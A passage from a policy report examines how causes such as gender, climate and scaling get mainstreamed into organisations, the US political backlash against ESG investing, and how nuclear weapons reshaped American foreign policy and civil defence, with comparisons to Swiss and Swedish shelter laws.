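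An earlier review led by Runhaar (2018) applied the same coding to climate adaptation. It found a similar gap between policy and action, but found that top-down rules helped more. Committed individuals, events that drew attention, such as floods, and subsidies from higher levels of government also mattered more. Runhaar and colleagues suggest that adaptation was newer and so depended more on outside money and attention.

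Gender mainstreaming has a long and mostly disappointing record in aid agencies. In 1997 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked for binding directives, accountable managers and specialist units. In 2012 evaluators at the African Development Bank reviewed about two dozen evaluations of donors' efforts. They found that leaders had supported the policy inconsistently, that staff had few incentives to carry it out, and that agencies had not given it enough money or people. Staff often took up new procedures with enthusiasm and then let them lapse. Agencies also kept such patchy records of results that the evaluators could say little about what women had gained.

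The agencies had therefore not carried out mainstreaming as the Council designed it, so its defenders can fairly say that nobody has properly tested the full version. But a design that so many agencies fail to carry out has a practical weakness, even if it might work in ideal conditions.

Funders have had similar trouble with "scaling", which means planning from the start for a programme to grow to the size of the problem. *Mainstreaming Scaling in Funder Organizations* (Cooley, Kohl and Linn, 2026) draws on case studies of 28 funders, eight of them private foundations, that tried to build scaling into all their work. The funders had made the most progress in leaders' speeches and mission statements, and the least in changing incentives and measurement. Staff felt overburdened with "unfunded mandates" and resisted new priorities on top of the old ones. Their employers still rewarded them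 for getting projects approved and money out on time.

The funders that had gone furthest had paid for dedicated units, staff and budgets. Cooley and colleagues think that a central unit is often necessary at first, but that front-line staff and their managers must eventually take over. Analytical tools helped only where scaling also counted in performance expectations and decisions about resources. The study has clear limits. The researchers used an AI system to score the cases, all of which the funders' own staff wrote or helped to write. They also lead the network that promotes scaling, and they picked funders known to be making serious efforts. These biases should have made the funders look better, which makes the gap between speeches and incentives more believable.

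### When integration changed decisions

Some duties to integrate a cause into other policy did change what the organisations bound by them did. The Endangered Species Act halted a dam that a federal agency had nearly finished. Congress required the master plans of major military bases to cover extreme weather, and that work continued under a defence secretary who scorned climate policy. The European Central Bank fined a Spanish bank for missing a deadline to assess its climate risks.

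Energy policy is a larger example. The auditors cite the Commission's finding that most energy savings in EU countries came from efficiency obligations or energy taxes rather than public investment. By 2019 the EU had cut its emissions to 24% below the 1990 level, beating its 20% target for 2020. Farm emissions stayed flat over a period when much of the farm budget was labelled as climate spending. But farm emissions are technically harder to cut than those from power generation, so this comparison doesn't show on its own that binding rules work better than labelled spending.

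All of these duties had legal force, yet legal provisions and regulation come last in the table above. One plausible reason is that the table's legal provisions include broad principles, such as the integration clause in the EU treaty. Such clauses don't specify an action or a deadline, or give anyone the power to stop a ministry that ignores them. By contrast, the Endangered Species Act prohibited a specific act and let citizens sue agencies, and the Spanish bank faced a binding deadline and a daily penalty. Because these are a handful of well-known successes, they show that specific, enforceable duties can work, but not how often they do.

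### Which designs dilute a cause

The riskiest design combines a general instruction to consider the concern with a spending target that the host body measures itself. Staff get no extra time or money, and the easiest way to comply is to relabel existing spending. The EU's farm payments came close to this. A cause keeps more influence when a specialist unit has its own budget, when someone outside the host body can block or penalise a decision, and when the accounts also record harm. The evidence is strongest for dedicated resources, and it comes from both the environmental cases and the funders. The argument for an outside veto rests on a few legal examples. The argument for recording harm rests mainly on the logic of the French system, since the auditors compared its reporting method with the EU's but did not test its effect on spending.

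The evidence is strong that policies and speeches promise more than organizations do, because researchers found this in environmental policy, gender equality and philanthropy. The evidence is much weaker on whether mainstreaming leaves a cause worse off, because none of these studies compared a cause that governments spread across many bodies with a similar one that they left to a separate agency. A diluted climate target may still have led to more climate spending than no target would have.

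Candel and Biesbroek also warn against assuming that more integration is always better, since some problems need only shared information or a single joint action. They doubt that creating a new policy field for a concern solves the problem either, because its institutions can become another silo with little influence on other ministries. The Brundtland commission made the same complaint about the environment agencies of the 1970s.

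## Why did climate in finance become a partisan fight?

Climate goals in the EU's farm budget lost force mainly through neglect, but in American finance politicians organised against them. Since 2021, Republican-run states have passed dozens of laws against banks and fund managers that take climate into account, and the main alliances in which those firms pledged to cut emissions have closed or shrunk.

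### How ESG tied climate to other causes

ESG investors consider environmental, social and governance issues when they decide which companies to invest in and how to vote as shareholders. The UN and about 20 large financial institutions promoted the idea in a 2004 report, *Who Cares Wins*. They argued that a company that pollutes, mistreats its workers or has a weak board may lose money later. By 2021 investors were putting nearly $650 billion a year into ESG funds.

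The ESG label covered carbon emissions, workforce diversity and the independence of boards, and rating firms usually merged them into one grade. In May 2022 the index company S&P Dow Jones dropped the electric car maker Tesla from its main ESG index, partly over claims of racial discrimination at a factory, but kept the oil company ExxonMobil. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called ESG a scam. Politicians who disliked diversity targets now had a reason to oppose climate policies under the same label.

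Fund managers were also using their votes more forcefully. In 2020 Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, told chief executives that climate risk was investment risk. In May 2021 BlackRock and its two main rivals, Vanguard and State Street, helped a small hedge fund win three seats on ExxonMobil's board.

### Texas and its imitators

In 2017 Texas barred its state and local governments from contracting with companies that boycott Israel. In 2021 lawmakers applied the same approach to companies that boycott fossil fuels (Senate Bill 13) and to banks that limit business with the gun industry (Senate Bill 19). Citigroup and other banks had adopted such limits after mass shootings in Las Vegas and at a Florida school.

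According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes Down Texas Anti-ESG Investment Law*, Senate Bill 13 requires the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, to list financial firms that boycott energy companies, and state pension funds must sell their holdings in those firms. Suppliers with ten or more employees must promise not to boycott fossil fuels before they can win a state contract worth more than $100,000. The law defines a boycott as any action "without an ordinary business purpose" to penalise fossil fuel companies or limit dealings with them. In August 2022 the comptroller, Glenn Hegar, listed BlackRock and nine European firms. Texas Public Radio (2022) reported that he called ESG an opaque and perverse system for pushing a social and political agenda.

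The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, circulated a version of the Texas law. Oklahoma passed its own law in 2022. OK Energy Today's *Second state rules anti-ESG law is unconstitutional* (2026) describes it as patterned on the Texas one. State treasurers could often act without a new law. West Virginia's treasurer stopped using a BlackRock fund in January 2022, and Louisiana, Missouri and Florida withdrew money from BlackRock later that year. In March 2024 a Texas school fund withdrew $8.5 billion from the company, less than 0.1% of the assets it managed.

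Most of the bills failed. Gibson and Sawyer's *2023 Statehouse Report* (2023), written for Pleiades Strategy, a climate consultancy that opposes the bills, counted 165 proposals in 37 states that year. Only 22 bills and six resolutions passed, according to Greg Hershman of the PRI, a UN-backed network of investors. Using Pleiades' figures, S&P Global (2024) reported six new laws in 2024, and ESG Dive (2025) reported that 11 of 106 bills passed in 2025, many of them in weakened form.

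Ballotpedia's *States enact 14 ESG-related bills in 2026* (2026) uses a broader definition and includes laws that support ESG. It lists 155 state laws between 2020 and 2026, which split almost entirely along party lines.

| Party in control of the state | Laws against ESG | Laws supporting ESG |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 94 | 0 |
| Democratic | 5 | 33 |
| Divided | 19 | 4 |

### What the Texas laws cost

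Cities and school districts in Texas borrow by selling bonds through underwriters, banks that buy the bonds and resell them to investors. After the two laws took effect on 1 September 2021, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Fidelity left this market. They had underwritten about 35% of the market's debt, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Borrowers tend to return to the same underwriter, so Garrett and Ivanov (2023), in *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, measured how much each borrower had relied on the five banks before the laws. If the banks' departure raised costs, the borrowers that had relied on them most should have seen the largest increases. Garrett and Ivanov also compared Texas borrowers with similar ones in other states, and checked that no comparable effect appeared when they pretended the laws had started in September 2019.

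Borrowing costs rose by about 0.1 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in a borrower's reliance on the five banks. They rose by up to 0.41 points for borrowers that had raised most of their money through those banks, or $410,000 a year on a $100 million bond. Where borrowers auctioned their bonds, fewer banks bid and the bids varied more. Garrett and Ivanov estimate the additional interest at $300–500 million on the $31.8 billion that Texas issuers borrowed in the first eight months. Even an extra 0.41 points on the whole sum would cost only about $130 million a year, so the estimate must cover several years of interest.

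The comparison is careful, but it cannot separate the effect of the climate law from that of the gun law, which took effect on the same day. Garrett and Ivanov think the gun law was aimed particularly at four of the five banks. Other banks may also have filled the gap after the first eight months.

Some Republican legislators took such costs seriously. In Wyoming, a coal state, the chief investment officer warned in January 2023 that cutting ties with large money managers would cost more than $500 million. All three of the state's anti-ESG bills failed that year, according to S&P Global (2023).

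### In the courts

Judges have not divided by party as neatly as legislators. In February 2026 Alan Albright, a federal judge appointed by President Trump, struck down Texas's Senate Bill 13 because its definition of a boycott covered protected speech, such as warning about the risks of fossil fuels, and was too vague for firms to follow. In May an appeals court let Texas enforce the law while the state appeals. Two of the three judges were Democratic appointees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026). The third, James Ho, wrote that the law "is about spending, not speech". But an appeals panel that heard the case on 5 November remarked that there "seems to be an arbitrariness" in the law, according to Brewer (2026), *5th Circ. Pushes Texas To Explain ESG Energy Boycott Law*.

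Oklahoma's Supreme Court ruled in April 2026 that the state could not apply its fossil fuel boycotter law to the public employees' pension fund. The law's ban on government contracts apparently survives, according to The Bond Buyer's *Oklahoma fossil fuel boycotter law ruled unconstitutional*.

Republican state attorneys general also turned to antitrust law. In November 2024 a group led by Texas sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which own large stakes in competing coal companies. The states argue that the three firms pressed these companies to produce less coal, which would raise electricity prices. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) reports that the court relied partly on allegations that the firms had joined climate initiatives and made parallel public commitments,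 which means that joining such an initiative can be treated as possible evidence of a conspiracy.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million. According to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026), it also agreed not to direct companies' strategies, threaten to sell their shares or submit shareholder proposals. In November 2026 a judge narrowed the case against BlackRock and State Street but let Iowa and Nebraska pursue claims on behalf of their electricity consumers. No court has yet decided whether the alleged conspiracy took place.

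### The rise and fall of the alliances

Investors founded Climate Action 100+ in December 2017 to put joint pressure on the companies with the highest emissions. In April 2021 Mark Carney, then a UN climate envoy, launched the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ), an umbrella for separate alliances of banks, insurers, fund managers and pension funds. By that November it had more than 450 members with $130 trillion in assets, a total that included everything they owned or managed, most of it unrelated to climate.

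The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, the banking arm of the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, began with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets.

The insurers' alliance collapsed first. Twenty-three state attorneys general wrote to its members in May 2023 about possible antitrust violations. Many left within weeks, and the alliance closed the following year. In February 2024 State Street, Pimco and JPMorgan's fund management arm left Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business.

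The six largest American banks left the banking alliance in the weeks after Trump's election in November 2024. In January 2025 BlackRock left the fund managers' alliance, which suspended its work days later, and GFANZ stopped requiring its members to belong to any of the alliances. The banking alliance relaxed its temperature target in April, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and the remaining members voted to close it in October, though Climate Action 100+ still operates.

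Legal threats were not the only reason. For *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change?*, Gosling, Hirt and Gimenes (2026) held workshops with representatives of more than 60 investors in New York, London, Amsterdam and Singapore. Participants complained that the coalitions took too much time, kept widening their scope and let some members do little of the work. Many also feared that they had set targets they could not meet, since a shareholder cannot make a board act against the company's commercial interests for long.

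### What firms stopped doing, and what they stopped saying

Leaving an alliance had little effect on banks' lending because membership had not changed it much. The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found in a 2024 working paper that members of the banking alliance had not cut credit to high-emission sectors any more than other banks had. According to a coalition of environmental groups, the 65 largest banks committed $869 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2024, $162 billion more than in 2023. The big American banks were members of the alliance until December 2024.

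Fund managers changed their conduct more, and began to do so before they left the alliances. BlackRock supported 47% of environmental and social shareholder proposals in the year to June 2021, about 7% two years later and under 2% by 2025. The company said the proposals had become more prescriptive and less useful to shareholders. Its chief executive, Larry Fink, said in 2023 that he had stopped using the term ESG because politicians had turned it into a weapon.

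Texas rewarded firms for changing what they said. Hegar's office announced that firms could get off the blacklist by quitting sustainable investing groups. It removed BlackRock in June 2025 after the firm left two climate initiatives, according to KSAT's *Texas law barring state investment in firms boycotting fossil fuels declared unconstitutional* (2026). BlackRock had held shares in Texas oil companies throughout. In May 2026, Fink and Governor Greg Abbott announced a $30 million gift from the firm to train 12,000 Texans in electrical trades, according to Bernd's *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (2026).

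### Competing explanations

Some people inside climate finance blame overreach. Dan Firger, who sells advice in the field, argues in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* that "mission creep" beyond financial materiality into social and political questions helped cause the backlash. The timing fits, since the Texas laws came just as fund managers began to use their votes for climate aims. But staying within financial materiality gave little protection. American bank regulators had treated climate purely as a risk to banks, yet they also withdrew their climate principles. Texas also listed firms that claimed ordinary business reasons for their decisions, and did not explain why it rejected those claims.

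Others blame an organised campaign by fossil fuel interests. Pleiades Strategy traced many of the 2023 bills to conservative and libertarian groups, some of which had ties to the industry. This explains why similar bills appeared in so many states so quickly, but it explains less well how they fared, since most failed, including those in Wyoming, where coal companies had as much to gain as anywhere.

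Polls suggest that the partisan division over climate is older than the ESG dispute. In Gallup surveys in the late 1990s, slightly under half of Republicans and of Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, against roughly two-fifths of Republicans. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat rose from 58% in the early 2010s to 78% in 2022, while the Republican share stayed at around 23%. Even in 2023, fewer than two in five Americans told Gallup they were at least somewhat familiar with ESG, about the same as two years earlier.

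The partisan gap in opinion best explains why the laws in Ballotpedia's count divide so neatly by party, but that gap was already wide by 2008, so it cannot explain why the laws began in 2021. The new conduct of fund managers explains the timing better, and the model bills explain why the laws looked alike. The public's low familiarity with ESG also suggests that politicians and advocacy groups started the fight, rather than voters. None of this evidence comes from a study that tested the explanations against one another.

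### Did the cross-cutting form make climate a target?

Because climate entered finance as part of ESG, it gained opponents who had no particular interest in coal or oil, such as gun owners and critics of diversity programmes who had grievances against the same banks. When Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced the Vanguard settlement, he promised to keep fighting fund managers that "push a woke agenda" at the expense of the country's energy supply. State laws also moved away from climate. Ballotpedia's count of laws against boycotts of particular industries peaked at 12 in 2023, and states then passed more laws to stop banks from closing customers' accounts on ESG grounds. Two of the 2026 laws restricted diversity programmes.

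Climate would probably have been a partisan issue even without ESG. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, America's largest climate law, worked mainly through tax credits for clean energy and imposed no requirements on pension funds, yet no Republican in Congress voted for it. The same investor practices also did not cause a similar fight everywhere. The Asian participants in the workshops run by Gosling and colleagues saw climate action as an uncontroversial part of economic growth.

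Treating climate as a concern of every field, including finance, gave more officials the means to fight over it. A state treasurer cannot repeal a federal climate law, but can move pension money or refuse a bank's bid. Fund managers depended on business from states run by both parties.

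## How did nuclear weapons change foreign policy and civil defence?

Climate policy added duties to existing pension boards, banks and military bases. The United States first proposed a more drastic approach to nuclear weapons, an international body that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make a bomb. When that proposal failed, American officials built much of their foreign policy around weapons they expected to keep. They also tried, with much less success, to involve every school and household in preparing for an attack.

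### The 1946 plans for international control

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, took charge of a committee on how countries might jointly control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired its consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. The consultants wrote most of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the State Department published as *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). Its foreword describes the report as "a place to begin".

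The consultants thought inspection would fail. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they warned that a body that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise new threats. They proposed a United Nations Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mines, run every plant with military uses and research both weapons and power. Countries could do safer work, such as running power stations, under licence. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no government would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed.

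President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan at the UN, and Baruch changed it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes his version and the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko's reply five days later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | UN authority owns uranium and runs all dangerous plants | Authority runs dangerous plants, private firms do most mining and refining | Treaty bans making and using atomic weapons |
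| Early steps | United States hands over bombs and plants in phases once the authority exists | Survey of Soviet resources | Countries destroy their bombs within three months |
| Violations | Openness and a balance of plants among countries | Swift punishment that no Security Council member can veto | National laws set the penalties, and the veto stays |

Baruch fought hardest over the veto, although Acheson and others pointed out that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, however the Security Council voted. The order of the steps in each plan mattered more. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining cards, the secrecy of its uranium and of its scientific progress, while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Gromyko's plan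 had the opposite flaw, because the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before they could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building any.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed this. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Stalin considered vital. Many American officials also saw no hurry, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the uranium to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. Historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so this account explains Washington's motives better than Stalin's.

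### Who may use the bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put American nuclear weapons, plants and research under a civilian commission. The army had backed a bill that gave officers a large role, and many rank-and-file Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the scientists' victory made international control harder to achieve. Scientists who might have worked on it spent their time lobbying Congress, and Republicans who sided with the military on the domestic bill tended to side with it against international control too.

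Presidents also took over a decision that commanders normally make. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his approval. In 1948 he refused the armed forces' request to hold the bombs, and a policy paper that September gave the president alone the power to decide whether to use them.

Civilian custody did not last. Truman began handing bombs to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War, and by the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the stockpile. President Eisenhower secretly gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. But presidential authority survived, and in 1962 President Kennedy strengthened it by ordering coded locks for American weapons in Europe, so that neither an ally nor a local commander could fire one alone.

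### Threats, guarantees and intelligence

In April 1950 officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department gave Truman a secret paper, NSC-68. They estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 200 atomic bombs by 1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack, and called for a rapid build-up of both nuclear and ordinary forces. Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South that June. American defence spending then roughly tripled within three years. The war probably did more to bring about this increase than NSC-68, which had argued for it.

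Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, thought the country could not afford high military spending indefinitely and relied on nuclear weapons in place of larger armies. Under a policy paper issued that October, the armed forces were to consider nuclear weapons as available for use as other munitions. Zaidi and Dafoe report that stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

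Eisenhower's nuclear threats had mixed results. He believed that nuclear hints had helped end the Korean War in 1953, but Stalin's death that March and a long military stalemate are also plausible explanations. During a 1955 crisis over islands held by Taiwan, he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet. China stopped shelling the islands that spring, but Mao had already approved a Chinese bomb programme in January.

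The United States also promised to protect other countries with its own nuclear weapons. It committed itself to defend Western Europe in the 1949 treaty that created NATO, and from 1954 it stationed nuclear weapons there. It gave Japan and South Korea similar protection. These guarantees gave allies a reason not to build their own bombs, but left them wondering whether an American president would risk New York to save Paris. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted it, and France tested a bomb in 1960. NATO later created a Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers from countries without nuclear weapons discussed how the alliance might use them.

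Governments had long spied on foreign armies, but nuclear weapons meant they had to keep a running count of a rival's arsenal. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, which had surprised most intelligence analysts. American spy planes photographed Soviet territory from 1956, and satellites did so from 1960. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 American analysts had concluded that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States.

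### Atoms for Peace and the arms control treaties

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology through a new international agency while limiting the spread of weapons. The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear development acceptable despite its risks, turn public attention from bombs to peaceful uses, and shape the emerging world order.

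The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with far less power than the authority the Americans had proposed in 1946. It inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. Y-12, the American weapons plant at Oak Ridge, notes in its account of the 1946 report that the consultants rejected this method. Röhrlich argues that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

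Fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion scatters downwind, made nuclear testing a public issue. An American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll in early 1954 contaminated about 7,000 square miles and burned Japanese fishermen 75 miles away, according to *Our Missing Shield*, a history of American civil defence (Yoshpe, 1981). Talks on a test ban stalled because the United States wanted at least seven inspection visits a year to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

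In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. The treaty still allowed underground tests. Radioactive fallout declined, but both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

In 1963, Kennedy warned that the 1970s might bring 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that had not tested a nuclear device by the start of 1967 promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. The five that had tested promised to help with civilian technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty probably helped keep that number low, but American security guarantees and the cost of a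 bomb programme also discouraged countries that could have built one.

Governments had negotiated limits on warships and banned poison gas before 1945, but arms control became permanent work only in the nuclear age. The American arms control agency employed people to prepare and verify agreements even in years when no negotiation was under way, and from 1969 American and Soviet delegations met regularly to discuss limits on long-range weapons.

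### Did nuclear weapons matter less than this suggests?

The political scientist John Mueller argued in a 1988 article that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace between the great powers. In his view, leaders who remembered the Second World War already had ample reason to avoid a third, and Soviet leaders knew what American industry could produce in a long war. He compared nuclear war to jumping from the 50th floor and conventional war to jumping from the fifth. The first is more frightening, but anyone who values life will avoid both. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa has similarly argued that the Soviet declaration of war did more than the atomic bombs to make Japan surrender in 1945.

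The political scientist Robert Jervis replied to Mueller that leaders have often started terrible wars because they expected to win quickly, and that nuclear weapons make this hope very hard to sustain. The Cuban missile crisis can support either side. Fear of nuclear war probably made both leaders more careful, but the crisis would not have happened without nuclear missiles. The dispute remains open because nobody can test how the Cold War would have gone without the bomb. Mueller accepts, however, that nuclear weapons changed defence budgets, military plans and political rhetoric, so governments reorganised themselves around the bomb whether or not it kept the peace.

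### Civil defence in schools and homes

Civil defence, the protection of civilians during an attack, involved everyone, whereas deterrence and treaties mostly occupied officials, soldiers and scientists. Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration in December 1950, and it soon planned shelters for 50 million people in likely target areas. Time's *A Place to Hide* reports that the shelters would cost $2 billion of the $3.1 billion the agency had requested. In his *Letter to the Speaker Proposing an Accelerated Civil Defense Program* (1951), Truman wrote that the country faced, for the first time in its history, the threat of a sudden devastating attack on its major cities.

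According to the encyclopedia entry *Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950*, many members of Congress disliked the cost or thought it unwise to build elaborate shelters for an attack that might never come. Teaching people to protect themselves was cheaper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* describes *Duck and Cover*, a 1951 film by the Federal Civil Defense Administration and the National Education Association, in which a cartoon turtle named Bert showed schoolchildren what to do. Schools held drills in which pupils crouched under desks or along corridor walls. Many cities also took part in a yearly national exercise. Protesters in New York refused to join it, and the government dropped it after 1961.

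Ducking could protect a child from flying glass some miles from a small bomb, but weapons grew more powerful faster than the advice changed. Yoshpe gives a blast radius of 2.8 miles for the bombs of 1950 and a blast area of about 314 square miles (a radius of ten miles) for the hydrogen device of 1952. Officials turned from sheltering city dwellers to evacuating them, and then back to shelters once they understood fallout. By mid-1954 the federal civil defence agency knew how far fallout could spread, but secrecy rules kept it from telling the public until February 1955. State and city officials, whom the 1950 act had made mainly responsible for civil defence, therefore lacked information they needed.

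Money was the other constraint. The table uses Yoshpe's figures for selected fiscal years, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Asked for | Granted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 403.0 | 31.8 | 8% |
| 1952 | 535.0 | 75.3 | 14% |
| 1953 | 600.0 | 43.0 | 7% |
| 1962 (new Office of Civil Defense) | 207.6 | 207.6 | 100% |
| 1963 | 756.9 | 128.0 | 17% |
| 1964 | 346.9 | 111.6 | 32% |
| 1965 | 358.0 | 105.2 | 29% |

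After 1965, officials asked for less money for civil defence. Because of inflation, the $100 million that Congress granted for 1980 bought less than the first year's $31.8 million.

### The 1961 shelter programme

Civil defence received full funding in only one year, after Kennedy's July 1961 speech on the Berlin crisis, in which he urged Americans to prepare for nuclear war. His officials chose the cheapest plan that promised to save many lives. Engineers would find rooms in existing buildings that blocked fallout, mark them with signs and stock them with food, water and medical kits.

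By mid-1967 surveyors had found fallout shelter space for 160 million people, against a target of 240 million, and building owners had licensed space for 99 million. There were enough supplies to keep 47 million people for two weeks. Some of the space counted only because the government had lowered its standard. The programme first required a protection factor of 100, meaning that someone inside would receive a hundredth of the radiation outside. During the Cuban crisis the government cut the factor to 40, which more than doubled the available space without any construction. Much of the space was in city centres, where people at home at night could not reach it, and fallout shelters give little protection against blast or fire.

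To fill the gap, the administration wanted to pay schools, hospitals and other non-profit institutions up to $25 for each new shelter space. Official studies estimated that, in a heavy attack on a 1970 population of 210 million, 66 million people would survive without protection and a complete system of fallout shelters would save another 48 million. At a federal cost of $2.35 billion, that comes to about $50 for each additional survivor if such an attack came. The estimates assumed that people would reach the shelters.

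F. Edward Hébert, a Louisiana congressman, opened hearings on the shelter bill in 1963 intending to kill it, but six weeks of testimony changed his mind, and the House passed the bill by two to one. In the Senate, Henry Jackson wanted a clear signal that President Johnson supported it. Steuart Pittman, the official in charge of civil defence, tried until the last minute to get one from the White House but failed. Jackson shelved the bill in March 1964, saying that the Senate should decide on shelters and missile defence together, and Pittman resigned.

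Yoshpe, who wrote his history for the federal emergency agency, blames presidents and Congress more than the public, citing surveys in which most Americans favoured an adequate programme. Pittman blamed weak leadership from the executive branch, not Congress or the public. Both men had reasons to defend civil defence, though the House vote supports Pittman's account. But presidents were unlikely to press for an unglamorous programme once their advisers relied on the threat of mutual destruction to prevent war. ORAU, an Oak Ridge research organisation, reports that civil defence funds shrank as this idea took hold.

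### The market for family shelters

The government also wanted families to build their own shelters. Virgil Couch, a civil defence official quoted in Mental Floss's *The Brief, Terrifying Time Americans Went All In on Fallout Shelters*, expected the shelter to become a normal part of the house, as the bathroom and the garage had. Federal housing officials offered to insure loans for approved designs. In the second half of 1961, the number of approved shelter franchises rose from 51 to 351, according to *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019), and thousands of other firms sold shelters without approval.

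Many of these products were bad. A swimming pool company in Las Vegas turned its pools upside down and sold them as shelters. A customer in Philadelphia noticed during construction that his shelter had no ventilation. Building rules in Portland, Oregon, required shelters to have a window. About 600 shelter companies went bankrupt within two years. Buyers tended to be rich. A contractor in St Louis told Time, in *The Sheltered Life*, that at least 80% of his units went into homes worth $50,000 to $100,000, when the median American home was worth about $12,000.

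Americans bought only about 200,000 shelters, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Fallout Shelters Never Caught On*. The country had some 53 million households, so that was fewer than one shelter for every 200. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* attributes the low sales to more than apathy, since many people distrusted the salesmen, doubted that the shelters would work or disliked the idea of buying safety that their neighbours could not afford.

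### Why Switzerland and Sweden built shelters

Switzerland passed a law in October 1963 that required shelters in new homes. Owners who do not build one must pay towards public shelters, at 400 to 800 francs per person according to Swissinfo. For a house with four places, that is 1,600 to 3,200 francs, a small part of the cost of building. Switzerland now has more shelter places than residents. Sweden began requiring shelters in many new buildings in the 1940s and ended up with about 65,000, enough for some seven million people.

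Both governments placed the duty on owners during construction, when a thicker basement is cheapest, so families who moved in later had nothing to decide. American officials, by contrast, asked each household to judge the risk of war, choose a design, find the money and trust a contractor. The Swiss method may suit causes that need something from everyone, because it asked for one specific thing at a convenient moment and let people pay instead. But it spared most people from thinking about nuclear war at all, so it is a poor model for a cross-cutting lens, which is meant to make people re-examine their work.

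Besides having different laws from the United States, both countries were neutral and less likely to suffer direct hits on many cities, so shelters could be expected to protect more people. Silvia Berger Ziauddin, a historian interviewed for WNYC's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers*, traces the Swiss programme to an older picture of the country as an island of calm in a sea of chaos. States and cities set American building codes, so Washington could not simply copy the Swiss rule. But Congress also never passed the 1963 bill's provision for shelters in federal buildings.

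Swiss compliance does not prove that the shelters would have worked. The largest, in two motorway tunnels under the Sonnenberg mountain in Lucerne, opened in 1976 with room for 20,000 people, a third of the city's population. *Inside Switzerland's largest nuclear bunker* (Bishop, 2016) gives its cost as 40 million francs, or 2,000 francs a place. In a 1987 exercise, one of the giant blast doors would not close properly, and the city later cut the shelter's capacity to about 2,000.

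## How did nuclear strategy become a new field of expertise?

The American officials who expected fallout shelters to save another 48 million people relied on a kind of analysis that hardly existed before 1945. Over the next 20 years, a small group of civilians, including economists, mathematicians and political scientists, made the study of nuclear war a profession.

### Why combat experience was no longer enough

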